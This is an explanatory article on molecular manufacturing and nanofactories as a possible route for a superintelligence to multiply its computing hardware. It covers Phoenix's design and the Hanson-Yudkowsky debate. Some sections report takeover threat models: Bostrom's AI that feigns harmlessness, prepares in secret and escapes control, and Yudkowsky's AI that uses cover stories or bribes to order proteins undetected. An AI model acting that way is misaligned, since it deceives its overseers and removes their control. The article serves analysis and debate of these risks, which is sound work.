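# Molecular manufacturing as a way for a superintelligence to multiply its computing hardware

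## What is molecular manufacturing, and what would a superintelligence want with it?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things in which machines guide individual molecules into chosen positions and bond them there. Nobody has built such a machine. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described the idea for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and gave a technical account of the physics, the machine parts and the layout of a factory in *Nanosystems* (1992). Newer texts often use the term "atomically precise manufacturing", which means roughly the same thing, according to Drexler in a conversation written up by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2015).

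Molecular manufacturing matters to debates about artificial intelligence because it might be used to make computers. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and engineering, would still run on physical hardware, its computing substrate. More hardware would let it run faster or in more copies. At present that hardware comes from an industry of mines, chip plants and power companies, which expands only as fast as people can build. Some accounts of a fast takeoff (a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, or to overwhelming power, within days to months) hold that a superintelligence could bypass this industry by designing factories that build with atomic precision, having them copy themselves, and then setting them to make computers. Anissimov and Mijic gave a popular version of this idea in a series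 for the magazine *GOOD*, in which self-copying manufacturing is one way for a superintelligence to overtake human industry.

Two capabilities projected in *Nanosystems* help explain the attraction. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists them as computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, and production systems that double the stock of capital in under 10⁴ seconds, or just under three hours. Both figures are calculated from designs on paper. A US National Research Council committee reviewed the book's analysis in 2006 and concluded that such quantities "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence" (quoted in Drexler 2006, *Engines of Creation 2.0*).

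### Building with positioned molecules

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, and the chemist chooses the temperature, solvent and catalyst to favor the wanted reaction over others. In mechanosynthesis, a machine carries a reactive molecule to a particular site and presses it there until a bond forms. The mechanical force can also supply the energy a reaction needs to start.

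Laboratories have carried out single steps of this sort. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a laboratory microscope to place nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X on a silicon surface, at four degrees above absolute zero. A fabricator, which older texts call an "assembler", would be a molecular-scale machine that performs mechanosynthesis by itself, step after step, under computer control.

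Drexler described a molecular assembler in 1986, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004) reproduce in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. It looks like a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, then moves the arm and changes the tool at its tip accordingly. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm adds them to a workpiece one group of atoms at a time. Drexler estimated that the arm could perform a million operations per second, and he gave two arguments for this speed. The first is an analogy with biology, where fast enzymes process almost a million molecules per second. The second is a scaling argument: an arm some fifty million times shorter than a human arm should be able to swing back and forth about fifty million times as often, so a million movements per second would be comparatively slow. An engineer could not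 work out how to build the arm from either argument. Seventeen years later, in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) still found no complete design for a fabricator, nor even a complete set of its parameters, and had to assume that one would be developed.

The raw chemicals that go into such a machine are its feedstock. They are usually small, carbon-rich molecules, because most designs build in diamondoid, a family of stiff, diamond-like materials made mostly of carbon. Designers choose diamondoid mainly for its stiffness. At room temperature every atom jitters, and an arm made of soft material would move too much to hit a chosen atomic site reliably. Diamondoid also simplifies the design work. Phoenix's factory consists largely of plain diamond, so an engineer can specify a part by its shape alone and fill the shape with the regular diamond lattice, without inventing new chemistry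 for each component. But a machine that handles only carbon and hydrogen can build only with those elements. Drexler's assembler was more general, but Freitas and Merkle point to a passage in *Engines of Creation* that denies it could build everything that could exist.

### Why one fabricator is useless, and what copying changes

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A fabricator that places a million atoms per second would need 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 1.6 billion years, to assemble it. A million fabricators working at once would still need 1,600 years. Large products therefore require a nanofactory, in which a vast number of fabricators each make a tiny block while other machinery joins the blocks into bigger ones until the product reaches full size. The tabletop nanofactory that Phoenix sketched has about 10¹⁷ active fabricators and would produce about four kilograms each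 time they all finish a block.

No outside workshop could make 10¹⁷ molecular machines one after another, so the fabricators would have to make them. Drexler's illustration from 1986 starts with a single replicator of a billion atoms, floating in a bottle of chemicals. At a million atoms per second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Each copy also builds copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and exceeds 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. The first replicator working alone would make only 36 copies in that time. Drexler added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. This is correct, because a billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so reaching a ton takes some 65 doublings, or 18 hours.

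For any starting point and any target, the number of doublings is

n = log₂(final mass / starting mass).

Phoenix assumes a fabricator that fills a cube 200 nanometres on a side. A solid diamond cube of that size contains about 1.4 billion atoms and weighs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. A ten-kilogram factory weighs 3.3 × 10¹⁷ times as much, which is about 58 doublings.

Phoenix's own building plan also takes about 58 doublings. Twelve doublings turn one fabricator into 4,096. These then build the first production module, a unit of some 14,000 fabricators and computer blocks, which adds a little under two doublings by mass. A further 44 doublings turn that module into the 1.8 × 10¹³ modules of a full factory, which weighs an estimated 9.4 kilograms. Both counts rest on the same assumed block, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that the machine could be built.

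The number of doublings depends on the logarithm of the growth in mass, so even a large error in the starting mass changes it little. If the first fabricator weighed ten times more than Phoenix supposes, the factory would need only about three fewer doublings. Growing from ten kilograms to ten thousand tonnes, a millionfold increase, would take just 20 more. Nearly all the mass is added near the end. Ten doublings before the factory reaches its full ten kilograms, everything built so far weighs about ten grams.

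The total growth time is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so 58 doublings take about two and a half days if the doubling time is one hour, two months if it is one day, and nearly five years if it is one month. Published designs give the replication time, which is how long a machine or factory takes to make one complete copy of itself. The doubling time is how long the total mass of working factories takes to double, and it also includes any wait for materials or power and the time needed to get the new factory running. The two are equal in Drexler's bottle, because the chemicals are already there and a finished copy starts work at once. Outside the bottle they may differ a great deal.

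### A factory is not a free-living replicator

The picture of a tiny machine multiplying in a bottle has caused lasting confusion because it suggests an artificial germ that could escape, feed on whatever it finds, and go on copying itself. The popular name for the worst case is "gray goo". A free-living replicator of that kind would have to find its raw materials in the natural environment, separate them from everything else, extract its own energy, and carry a full set of instructions inside its body. Living things such as bacteria do all of this, but engineering a machine to do it is much harder than engineering one that only copies itself.

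In Phoenix's nanofactory design, feedstock, coolant and power enter from outside, and a central source broadcasts the building instructions to every production module. If any of these is cut off, production stops. The individual machines inside don't need to be able to copy themselves. Phoenix discusses molecular mills, which are conveyor systems in which each station repeats one chemical operation. No such station could make another like itself, though a large enough set of different stations might together make every part of the set. In that case, only the factory as a whole could copy itself.

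Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described "replicating assemblers", but he recalled in 2006 that even these were supposed to depend on specially prepared materials, and that further study showed the approach to be needlessly complex and inefficient. *Nanosystems* replaced them with desktop-scale factories. By then, according to Drexler, the idea of the self-copying "nanobot" had spread through films and games, and many scientists dismissed the whole subject because of it.

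The argument about computing hardware requires only the factory. Objections specific to free-living nanobots, such as that they could not digest arbitrary matter, don't apply to a factory fed with purified chemicals. The factory is simpler than a free-living nanobot, but it depends on others to produce its feedstock, generate its electricity and carry away its heat, and these suppliers have to grow along with it. Writers on self-copying machines use the word "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a system can provide for itself. A nanofactory might make all of its own parts and still have low closure in materials and energy, in which case the pace of ordinary industry would limit its growth.

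### The argument as a chain

Spelled out, the route from a superintelligence to a great deal more computing power has six links:

1. **Design the machine.** The superintelligence needs plans for a fabricator, and for the factory around it, that work in real matter as well as in simulation.
2. **Build the first one.** Today's laboratory tools, or better tools made with them, have to produce a device that no laboratory can make at present.
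3. **Copy it.** The first fabricator has to produce working copies, and the copies working copies of their own, through some 58 doublings to reach a single ten-kilogram factory and more to reach an industry.
4. **Feed and power the copies.** Each doubling of the factories doubles their demand for feedstock, energy and cooling.
5. **Turn the output into computers.** A factory busy making factories makes no processors. At some point production has to switch over, and the new hardware has to be connected, supplied with power and loaded with software.
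6. **Gain capability from them.** The additional computing has to make the AI better at something that matters, which it may not do if the AI is short of something else, such as the results of experiments.

The slowest step sets the pace of the whole process. The first fabricator has to be designed and built before any copying starts, so the time this takes adds to the time for growth. If it takes a year and each doubling afterwards takes an hour, the first ten-kilogram factory is ready after a year and two and a half days. Cutting the doubling time to fifteen minutes would save less than two days. During growth, copying and supply go on side by side, and the slower one sets the doubling time. Fabricators that could copy themselves in an hour will double only once a month if the feedstock supply doubles once a month.

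Published studies cover these links unevenly. *Nanosystems* and Phoenix's paper are mostly about the third, with a good deal on power and cooling. Phoenix calculates a minimum fabrication time for getting from a first fabricator to a full-size factory, but declines to estimate the time for debugging and redesign, and only hopes that a simple design would keep it short. Both works assume that the engineers are human. The argument for a fast takeoff depends on a superintelligence replacing them and shortening the first two links, about which the least is known, to days or weeks.

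The steps in this chain can partly overlap. Designers could work on the computers while the factories are still multiplying, and the first new computers could help improve later factories. That help can begin only once a factory works well enough to make computers, so it cannot shorten the wait for the first fabricator.

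## Who has argued for the fast scenario, and what did its critics answer?

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a superintelligence completing the first two links of the chain, design and first construction, in about a week. He drafted the chapter in 2006 for a book on global catastrophes. The economist Robin Hanson debated him at length in late 2008 and doubted that any small group or single machine could outgrow the world economy on its own.

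### A week to "rapid infrastructure"

Yudkowsky starts from a mind that already thinks about a million times faster than a person. It would do some 19,000 years of thinking in a week, and a technician carrying a test tube across a room would hardly seem to move. Such a mind would need a way to act on the world at closer to its own speed. Yudkowsky calls this rapid infrastructure and proposes molecular manufacturing as a way to get it. The elementary operations are fast, and atoms are a ready supply of precise, identical parts, so molecular machines could copy themselves.

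In outline, the AI designs proteins that fold into shapes it can predict, has commercial laboratories make them, and persuades someone to combine them. The proteins form a crude machine, which builds a somewhat better one, and so on until the tools are made of harder materials and no longer depend on protein.

Yudkowsky's week begins when the AI can first predict how its proteins will fold, so it excludes the time the AI needs to become that capable. He remarks that a rush courier might shorten the week, which implies that the AI spends some of it waiting for deliveries. He presents the scenario as one he happened to think of and a smarter mind would improve on. In his view, if one path were blocked, the AI would take another, much as an intruder combines several minor flaws to gain full control of a computer.

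This is a fair answer to critics who attack one step of one route, but it doesn't support the one-week timeline. Having many routes makes it more likely that one of them works, but that one could still take longer than a week. A week also leaves little room for failure. If ordering, making and shipping a batch of proteins took three days, the AI would have time for only two batches, so its designs would have to work after at most one correction.

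The AI in this chapter wants the factories so that it can control the physical world. It is already superintelligent without extra hardware. Yudkowsky writes that molecular nanotechnology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains together. But he says this while discussing whether people will scan brains into computers before they build AI, and he treats such hardware as a danger because it might make it easier to build an AI without making it easier to build a safe one.

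### A factory that absorbs its own supply chain

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over how quickly an AI could improve itself. Hanson used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as one test case. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968 and planned to use its tools to build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having displaced much. Hanson asked why a small AI project should do better.

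Yudkowsky argues in his essay "Total Nano Domination" that a group that owned a nanofactory might keep reinvesting its gains without waiting for the rest of the economy. A team that writes software still buys its chips from a chip maker and its electricity from a power company, and it can't improve either one. Its gains compound only through the steps it carries out itself. A nanofactory would carry out many more of those steps, since it could make its own parts and, if it could also make solar cells, supply its own energy.

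Yudkowsky illustrates the difference by imagining machines sent back in time. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950 probably couldn't take over the world with it, because the computer industry depends on chip factories that did not yet exist, but someone who received a nanofactory and a library of finished designs for power generators and surveillance devices might be able to. The library matters a great deal because it spares the recipient the design work. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, writing that an owner who failed would do so for lack of new designs, not for lack of factories.

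The essay brings in computing power through "uploads", which are human minds copied into software. Suppose that nanofactories are already widespread and one country produces the first working uploads a day before its rivals. On molecular-scale computers, they might start at ten thousand times human speed. An hour would give them about a year to improve their own software. If that made them ten times faster, the next hour would give them about another ten years.

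Hanson asked whether this scenario depended on a doubling time of much less than a day, which would let the leading team make more computers than all its rivals combined. Yudkowsky replied that it did not depend on producing material. He guessed that something like a cubic meter of these computers and a megawatt of electricity would be enough for the uploads to outnumber a group of biological humans, and the scenario assumes that much hardware is already available. So even here, where computing matters most, the leading team wins by running better software on existing machines. Yudkowsky added that if uploads came before molecular-scale computers, they might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage. He did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought somebody would first use such powerful computers to build a dangerous AI.

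### Partial copying and the value of a head start

"Total Nano Domination" also contains much of the case against a sudden breakaway. Yudkowsky points out that self-replication comes in degrees, since a factory might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need an expensive computer chip. If twenty-five countries are racing and sharing some of their results, no country suddenly gains self-replication while the others have nothing. By the time one country has machines that copy themselves from raw materials in the environment, others have machines that do so from prepared feedstock, and all of them still have nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that development would be smooth and widely shared, mainly because products would still be hard to design and debug after they became easy to make.

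Simple arithmetic bears out part of this. Let c be the share of its own mass that a factory can make, and S the mass of missing parts that outsiders deliver each day. The mass of new factories completed per day cannot then exceed

G = S / (1 − c).

A factory that imports one kilogram of parts a day can build at most 1.3 kilograms of new factory a day if it makes 25 percent of its own parts, 2 at 50 percent, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Most of the gain comes in the last few percent, and at 100 percent this limit disappears. Countries could therefore approach full self-replication gradually, as Yudkowsky suggests, and the first to reach it could still pull ahead abruptly.

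How much the last gap matters depends on scale. A ten-kilogram factory that can make all but one percent of itself needs only 100 grams of bought parts, and a project could stockpile enough for many such factories. Ten million tonnes of factories would need 100,000 tonnes of bought parts. If those parts are processors, the project would need a vast chip industry to keep growing, and it set out to avoid that dependence.

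The value of a head start can be calculated in the same spirit. If two groups' factories double in time T and one group begins earlier by time L, the leader has

2^(L/T)

times as much as the follower for as long as both keep doubling. With a doubling time of one month, a week's lead is worth 18 percent. With a doubling time of one day, it is worth a factor of 128. At one hour the formula gives 168 doublings, enough to turn a single one of Phoenix's assumed fabricators into a mass thousands of times that of the Sun, so growth would have run into some physical limit days earlier. Yudkowsky first writes that whoever got self-copying machines a week ahead could take over the world. He then takes it back, because the owner would also need weapons or some other means of governing, and those take a lot of engineering.

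Hanson also raised a doubt about motive. He accepted that a group with a sudden lead in uploads could gain enormous wealth, and that it might turn this into military power if it believed it was in a total war. But he argued that most winners in a modern economy spend their gains within a system of peace and property and do little harm to others. He worried that describing a technology as a race for world domination could help to make it one. His point about motive applies to companies and governments, but it offers less reassurance about a superintelligence with aims of its own, which might not care about staying within that system.

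### Hanson's case for interdependence

The economic objection predates the debate. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that futurists tend to expect too much self-sufficiency, or autarky. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and so did a small tribe of our ancestors. Modern people buy goods made in distant places, with parts from other distant places. They pay for the transport because specialists who work near one another become much better at their work. Hanson suspects that futurists still unconsciously picture the tribe. His examples of these dreams include early space colonies and the self-copying general-purpose factory, which he calls "genie nanotech".

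Hanson also noted that about 15 percent of economic output at the time went on manufacturing, and about 5 percent on the physical capital used for it. He expected atomic precision by itself to directly reduce only the cost of that capital. A genie factory would also have to take any design, work out how to make it, and handle quality control, waste and errors without human help. He judged that this would require artificial intelligence far beyond anything available then.

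These figures measure savings at today's level of output, but the fast scenario is about growth. Equipment that makes more equipment can expand a great deal even if it starts as a small share of the economy. The takeoff argument also starts by assuming the very capable AI that Hanson found missing, so his point about automation is a stronger objection to a nanotechnology revolution run by people than to one run by a superintelligence.

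Hanson's December 2008 post "Whither Manufacturing?" finds no general law of increasingly local production. Hanson thinks enthusiasts for home nanofactories learned too much from personal computers, which spread even though many people in the 1970s expected everyone to share time on a few huge machines. Small local plants can deliver faster and offer more variety, but large ones are often cheaper. For bulk materials, output rises roughly with a plant's volume and the cost of its machinery with its surface area, so cost grows as about the two-thirds power of output. A plant with a thousand times the output therefore needs machinery that costs about a hundred times as much, or a tenth as much per unit of output.

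That rule applies better to tanks and pipes than to a nanofactory. Phoenix's design grows by adding identical modules, so ten times the output takes about ten times the machinery, and one big factory has little advantage over many small ones. But a conventional chemical plant would probably make the purified chemicals that feed the nanofactory, and the savings from size would remain there. Molecular manufacturing could therefore be local in its final stage and still depend on a few large suppliers.

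Yudkowsky's counterexample was computing. Sending information cost almost nothing, yet the typical computer used its own general-purpose processor rather than sending hard tasks to distant specialized machines. The example holds up poorly now that large AI models run mostly on specialized processors in distant data centers. Hanson had already noted in 2008 that computing was becoming less local.

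Hanson questions whether anyone would choose to build a self-sufficient factory, given what they would give up by not trading, but he does not say that one is physically impossible. A company would weigh that loss, but an AI that was hiding from people, or in conflict with them, might accept a good deal of waste in return for independence. Efficiency also matters less than it first appears, because an isolated system only has to grow faster than its surroundings. Hanson estimates that the world economy has doubled roughly every fifteen years over the past century. A self-sufficient factory that doubled every month would grow from ten kilograms to ten million tonnes in two and a half years, while the economy around it grew by about 12 percent.

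The rest of the objection, which is substantial, concerns knowledge. Progress in each part of the world has depended on progress in the others. According to Hanson, producers often don't really know how they achieve the quality they do, so nobody could simply look it up. In the comments under "Whither Manufacturing?" he observed that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build its equipment undetected. Yudkowsky answered that a fairly clever machine could find cover stories or bribes, and that an order for proteins need not alarm a laboratory. When Hanson doubted that a few mail-order proteins would be enough, Yudkowsky pointed to ribosomes, the machines in cells that make proteins, as general molecular factories that can copy themselves. Hanson replied that the scenario assumed an extreme degree of intelligence, in which a week-old box that had done nothing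 visible except order some proteins would know how to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both accept that molecular manufacturing is physically possible. They disagree mostly about whether one mind could acquire, largely by thinking, the practical knowledge that an economy now spreads over millions of people. A superintelligence could copy what people have written down, but it would have to work out the rest or find it by experiment. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes a related complaint, that people have thought hard about how good AIs might be and much less about how hard particular technologies would be to develop. The essay recommends choosing one technology, defining it concretely, and stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical tools they have. Yudkowsky did not base his one-week timeline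 on such an estimate, and Hanson did not supply one either.

### What the factories are for in later versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the takeover scenario more systematically in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An online summary, *Superintelligence 8*, divides it into four stages. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. The AI then becomes the main contributor to its own improvement, causing an intelligence explosion. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to be harmless and escaping human control if it has to. It acts openly only in the last stage. Bostrom also retells Yudkowsky's protein route as an example of what such an AI might do.

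The jump in intelligence is the second stage, before any open building in the physical world, so molecular factories cannot cause it. They would serve an AI that is already superintelligent. In an earlier paper, Bostrom (2009) likewise treated molecular nanotechnology as a possible source of weapons more destructive than nuclear bombs or biological agents, and listed superintelligent machines as a separate danger.

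Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, return to the idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with more examples from biology. They point out that single-celled algae are solar-powered factories a few microns across, that some species copy themselves within hours, and that trees build wood mostly out of air. A superintelligence that thought ten thousand times faster than people would do a thousand years of thinking in about a month. Their "best wild guess" is that it could learn to design its own living things in less than a week. They cite the AI program AlphaFold as support. It predicts protein shapes, a task that skeptics in 2008 had expected to hold up a superintelligence for months.

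The book's fictional AI, Sable, already runs billions of machines on every continent before molecular manufacturing enters the story. It reaches superintelligence by understanding and rewriting its own workings. It then spends a week experimenting with ribosomes and perhaps another week or a month improving its tools. After that, cell-sized factories copy themselves once an hour and build things including quantum computers and fusion power plants. Sable gains both control and computing power from them, but it had won control of the world by other means, and the computers come after the intelligence explosion.

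The book's online supplement gives the technology a larger role. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* says that self-copying machines would give whoever has them first a permanent and decisive advantage, and that a superintelligence would probably find something at least as powerful. It adds that the book's argument does not depend on this, since humanity would lose to a superintelligence anyway. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, concedes that waiting for experimental results would slow an AI down, but says the delay would be small.

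The supplement's doubling times for algae are measurements. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recent strain in just over two. This shows that living cells can copy themselves this quickly on solar power, but they cannot make diamond or processors. The hourly doubling time for diamond-like machines is a calculation that the supplement traces to *Nanosystems*. The supplement describes these machines as living on sunlight and air, but the factory in *Nanosystems* is a desktop-scale system. Designing machines that can feed themselves outdoors would be a harder problem for an AI than the one Drexler analyzed.

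For free-living machines, the supplement relies on a calculation by Robert Freitas, in which replicators drawing on sunlight and air could black out the sky in less than three days. Freitas took this as a limit on how fast it could happen, but a footnote explains that the figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because some of his cautious assumptions lengthen the estimate and others shorten it. The supplement suggests that the true physical limit might be three hours or thirty days.

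Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), though its reviewer grants that an overconfident forecaster can still turn out to be right. The missed date is weak evidence about whether the machines could work. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on a later version of Yudkowsky's scenario, addresses that question. Its author asked Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, what experimenters in mechanosynthesis have achieved.

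## How would a nanofactory build a copy of itself?

Arguments about a fast takeoff usually assume a nanofactory that takes in chemicals and makes more nanofactories, without describing how it works inside. The most detailed published account of what might be inside is Phoenix's design for a tabletop factory. The factory would weigh 9.4 kilograms, fill about half a cubic metre, and make four kilograms of diamondoid per product cycle, the time every fabricator needs to complete one block. All these figures are calculated from an unbuilt design and depend on a fabricator that does not exist. Phoenix warns that, with so much unknown, "any numerical results must be viewed with suspicion".

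### Joining blocks, eight at a time

Each fabricator makes a cubic block 200 nanometres on a side, about its own size. If a typical part is ten nanometres across, the block has room for 8,000 parts, compared with about 450 in a car engine. One block might hold a simple computer processor, another a bank of electric motors, and another a new fabricator. Many blocks would be plain diamond.

Machinery then joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, eight of those into one twice as wide again, and so on, in a process called convergent assembly. After 19 rounds, the 200-nanometre blocks have formed a cube 10.5 centimetres across. The idea comes from Drexler. In a comparison that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, he says that if robots assembled a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots assembled each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on down, only ten levels would separate the car from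 molecules.

The small stages can easily keep up with the large ones. Drexler explains in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that machines of different sizes move at about the same speed, so a machine a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often. The largest pieces therefore limit the overall speed. Ralph Merkle proposed a similar scheme in which the pieces double in width 30 times, from one nanometre to one metre. Freitas and Merkle calculate that its last joining step would take about 100 seconds. Each earlier step takes half as long as the one after it, so the other 29 together add only about another 100 seconds.

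Phoenix's factory repeats two basic plans. The first is the production module, a box about 16 by 16 by 12 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Fabricators cover two facing walls in grids of 81 by 81. Only 4,096 on each wall work at any time, 8,192 in all, and the other 4,930 are spares in case radiation disables some. Small cranes lift the finished blocks off each wall and join them in four rounds into a single block 3.2 microns wide. A computer on a third wall controls the module.

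The second plan is a stage in which smaller units sit on both sides of a central tube. Cranes in the tube join the blocks that arrive from the sides, then pass the results out the end into the tube of the next larger stage.

| Level | Made up of | Delivers per product cycle | Number in the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production module | 8,192 active fabricators, 4,930 spares | 2 blocks, 3.2 microns wide | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
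| Gathering stage | 4 production modules | 8 blocks, 3.2 microns wide | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| First assembly stage | 8 gathering stages | 8 blocks, 6.4 microns wide | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Fourteenth assembly stage | 8 thirteenth stages | 8 blocks, 5.25 cm wide | 1 |

A final step joins the last eight blocks into the finished cube.

The cranes join blocks without bolts or glue, using rows of tiny ridges that cover each block's faces. When two faces meet, the ridges slide between one another and split open, and a thin wedge drops into each split to keep it open. Attraction between the very close surfaces pulls the parts into place. Phoenix estimates that even the smallest such joint would keep about 47 percent of the strength of solid diamond. Bare diamond faces might bond directly into a stronger joint, but nobody had demonstrated a seamless one, so the design does not rely on direct bonding.

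### How instructions, power and coolant reach the fabricators

A full-size product contains about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ blocks of up to 1.4 billion atoms each, too many for a file to list every movement, so the design relies on repetition. A central computer broadcasts one stream of instructions to all the production modules. Each module's computer uses the module's position in the factory to determine which blocks belong there, then passes the relevant instructions to its fabricators. All fabricators making the same kind of block perform the same movements at the same time, and the modules don't need to communicate with one another. Phoenix considers 100 gigabytes a reasonable size for the factory's complete description, and a terabyte the worst case.

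Thin rods in the tube walls carry the instructions by moving back and forth. Six rods side by side could carry the whole stream, although the tubes they run through total 160,000 kilometres in length. Spinning shafts or graphite wires carry power along the same route. The factory might draw about 200 kilowatts, and Phoenix calculates that a single diamond shaft 140 microns thick could in theory carry all of it.

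A single fluid supplies the feedstock and cools the factory. It flows past the outer side of each fabricator wall, where the fabricators take in the molecules they need. The fabricators release finished blocks on the inner side, into a space that has to stay free of stray reactive molecules. The fluid also carries tiny capsules of ice, which absorb heat by melting and keep the factory at 0 °C.

The coolant channels are only one micron by 16 microns in cross-section, which makes pumping difficult. Doubling a channel's length doubles its resistance. It also doubles the heat to be removed, so the coolant must flow twice as fast. The required pressure therefore rises with the square of the length. Phoenix divides the factory into eight slabs with separate coolant supplies, which cuts the pressure by a factor of 64, to about six atmospheres.

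The 9.4 kilograms does not include the coolant, as Freitas and Merkle point out in their summary. Phoenix puts the volume to be filled with fluid at 0.23 cubic metres. If the fluid is about as dense as water, it weighs around 230 kilograms, nearly 25 times as much as the factory. The factory does not have to build this fluid atom by atom, but every copy needs its own supply.

### What goes into a copy, and how it gets out

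In Phoenix's design, the factory has to make few kinds of parts. Apart from the fabricators, nearly everything, including the walls, cables, cranes and shafts, is plain diamond or graphite. The computers are mechanical and use a few kinds of sliding rods, springs and cams in many combinations. Each fabricator may need a few metal atoms as a catalyst. The factory gets a little neon or argon from outside, along with its feedstock, coolant and power.

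Size is a more awkward problem. The factory takes up about 300 times the volume of the largest cube it can make in one cycle, so it cannot make a copy at full size. Most of that volume is empty, however. The fabricators and computers account for about three quarters of the mass but only half a percent of the volume. Phoenix proposes building the copy with its cranes folded up, its tubes creased along their length, and its walls collapsed against each other. It would then unfold inside a protective balloon, with its joints locking as the faces meet.

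The copy might fold into 3.5 litres, the volume of three full-size products, and its mass is a little under two and a half times the output of one cycle. Three product cycles would therefore provide enough volume and mass. Phoenix estimates three or four cycles per copy, which allows for an extra one to replace blocks damaged by radiation.

The unfolding is one of the less developed parts of the design. In a 2004 critique, the blogger selenite0 asked what would push the folded structure open. Phoenix replied that inflation would be enough because tension holds the structure together. The blogger answered that rigid plates cannot stretch like a balloon, and that latches, springs or gas seals would all add mass. Phoenix's paper mentions small folding trusses that could move parts into position, but its mass budget has no entry for them. The extra mass might be small, but nobody in the exchange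 calculated it.

### A ladder of about sixty machines

Growing from one fabricator to a full-size factory would take about 58 doublings and involve about 60 different devices. Each device would build a successor roughly twice its size, rather than an exact copy of itself.

The process starts with a single fabricator on a surface in a dry chamber. Experimenters connect four probes to it, with carbon nanotubes supplying power and hollow glass needles, whose tips are about 30 nanometres wide, supplying feedstock. It builds two fabricators side by side in a shared shell. Later devices are flat sheets of fabricators, and each sheet makes a double layer that unfolds into a single sheet of twice the area. Outside computers control the devices up to this stage. Next comes the first production module, which has its own computer and spares. Later devices combine modules into stages and stages into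 a factory.

Phoenix expects most of these devices to need little new engineering. This is plausible for the larger devices, because going from one module to a full factory involves only 15 sizes of stage, most of them enlarged versions of one another. The full factory is 44 doublings from a single module. A gathering stage holds four modules, which accounts for two doublings, and each of the 14 assembly stages holds eight of the stage below, which accounts for three more (2 + 14 × 3 = 44).

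The lower part of the ladder introduces more new features. Within about 14 doublings, control has to move from outside probes to an onboard computer, boxes with working cranes have to replace flat sheets, and spare fabricators and active cooling have to come into use. A mistake in any of these changes would halt progress until someone found and corrected it. Phoenix's minimum of about 40 days for the whole ladder assumes that every device works the first time.

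### Programmable arms or molecular mills

The fabricator in this design is essentially a programmable arm. It can place a molecule anywhere within reach, so one machine can make many different parts, but it has to move a large mechanism to add each molecule. Phoenix took the general idea from a design that Merkle published in 1999. According to Freitas and Merkle, that earlier design needs about 1,000 control pulses to add one atom.

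Drexler's factory in *Nanosystems* does most of its chemistry with molecular mills instead, which are conveyor systems whose stations each repeat one operation. The belt moves only a short distance each time, nothing has to calculate a path, and the machinery can recover more of the energy. Freitas and Merkle describe the mills making blocks up to about a micron wide, which arms then join into products of about one kilogram. They add that the factory could also copy itself if it can make all its own components.

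That condition is hard to meet with mills, because each kind of part needs its own row of stations. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* compares two deliberately extreme cases. One is a single arm with a simple controller, which would contain about ten million atoms in all and take some 28 hours to copy itself. The other is a set of mills. If each station adds one atom, a part of 10,000 atoms needs 10,000 stations, and at a million atoms per station the mill contains ten billion atoms. Hall supposes that 100 kinds of part would be enough and doubles the total to allow for the supporting structure and assembly machinery. The resulting system would contain two trillion atoms and could process its own mass in two milliseconds, if feedstock, energy and instructions could reach it that quickly.

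The comparison makes mills look attractive, but the figure of 100 kinds is an assumption. Phoenix found that nobody had worked out how many stations a self-copying set would need. The number could grow unpredictably, since each new part of the factory might require another mill, and changing a part might mean changing the mill that makes it. Phoenix therefore chose arms for a first factory, but noted that a combination would probably be better, with mills making small diamond blocks and arms doing the detailed work. According to Bradbury's *Moving closer to "real" molecular manufacturing*, less than two years later Drexler and John Burch had an improved factory design that was expected to be considerably more efficient.

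Arms could also build the mills. Hall calculated that one arm working alone would need more than 600 years to build the complex system. If it first copied itself for 17 generations, the resulting 131,072 arms could finish the job about three weeks after the copying began. It is best to switch from copying to building when the copiers' combined size reaches about 69 percent of the size of the job.

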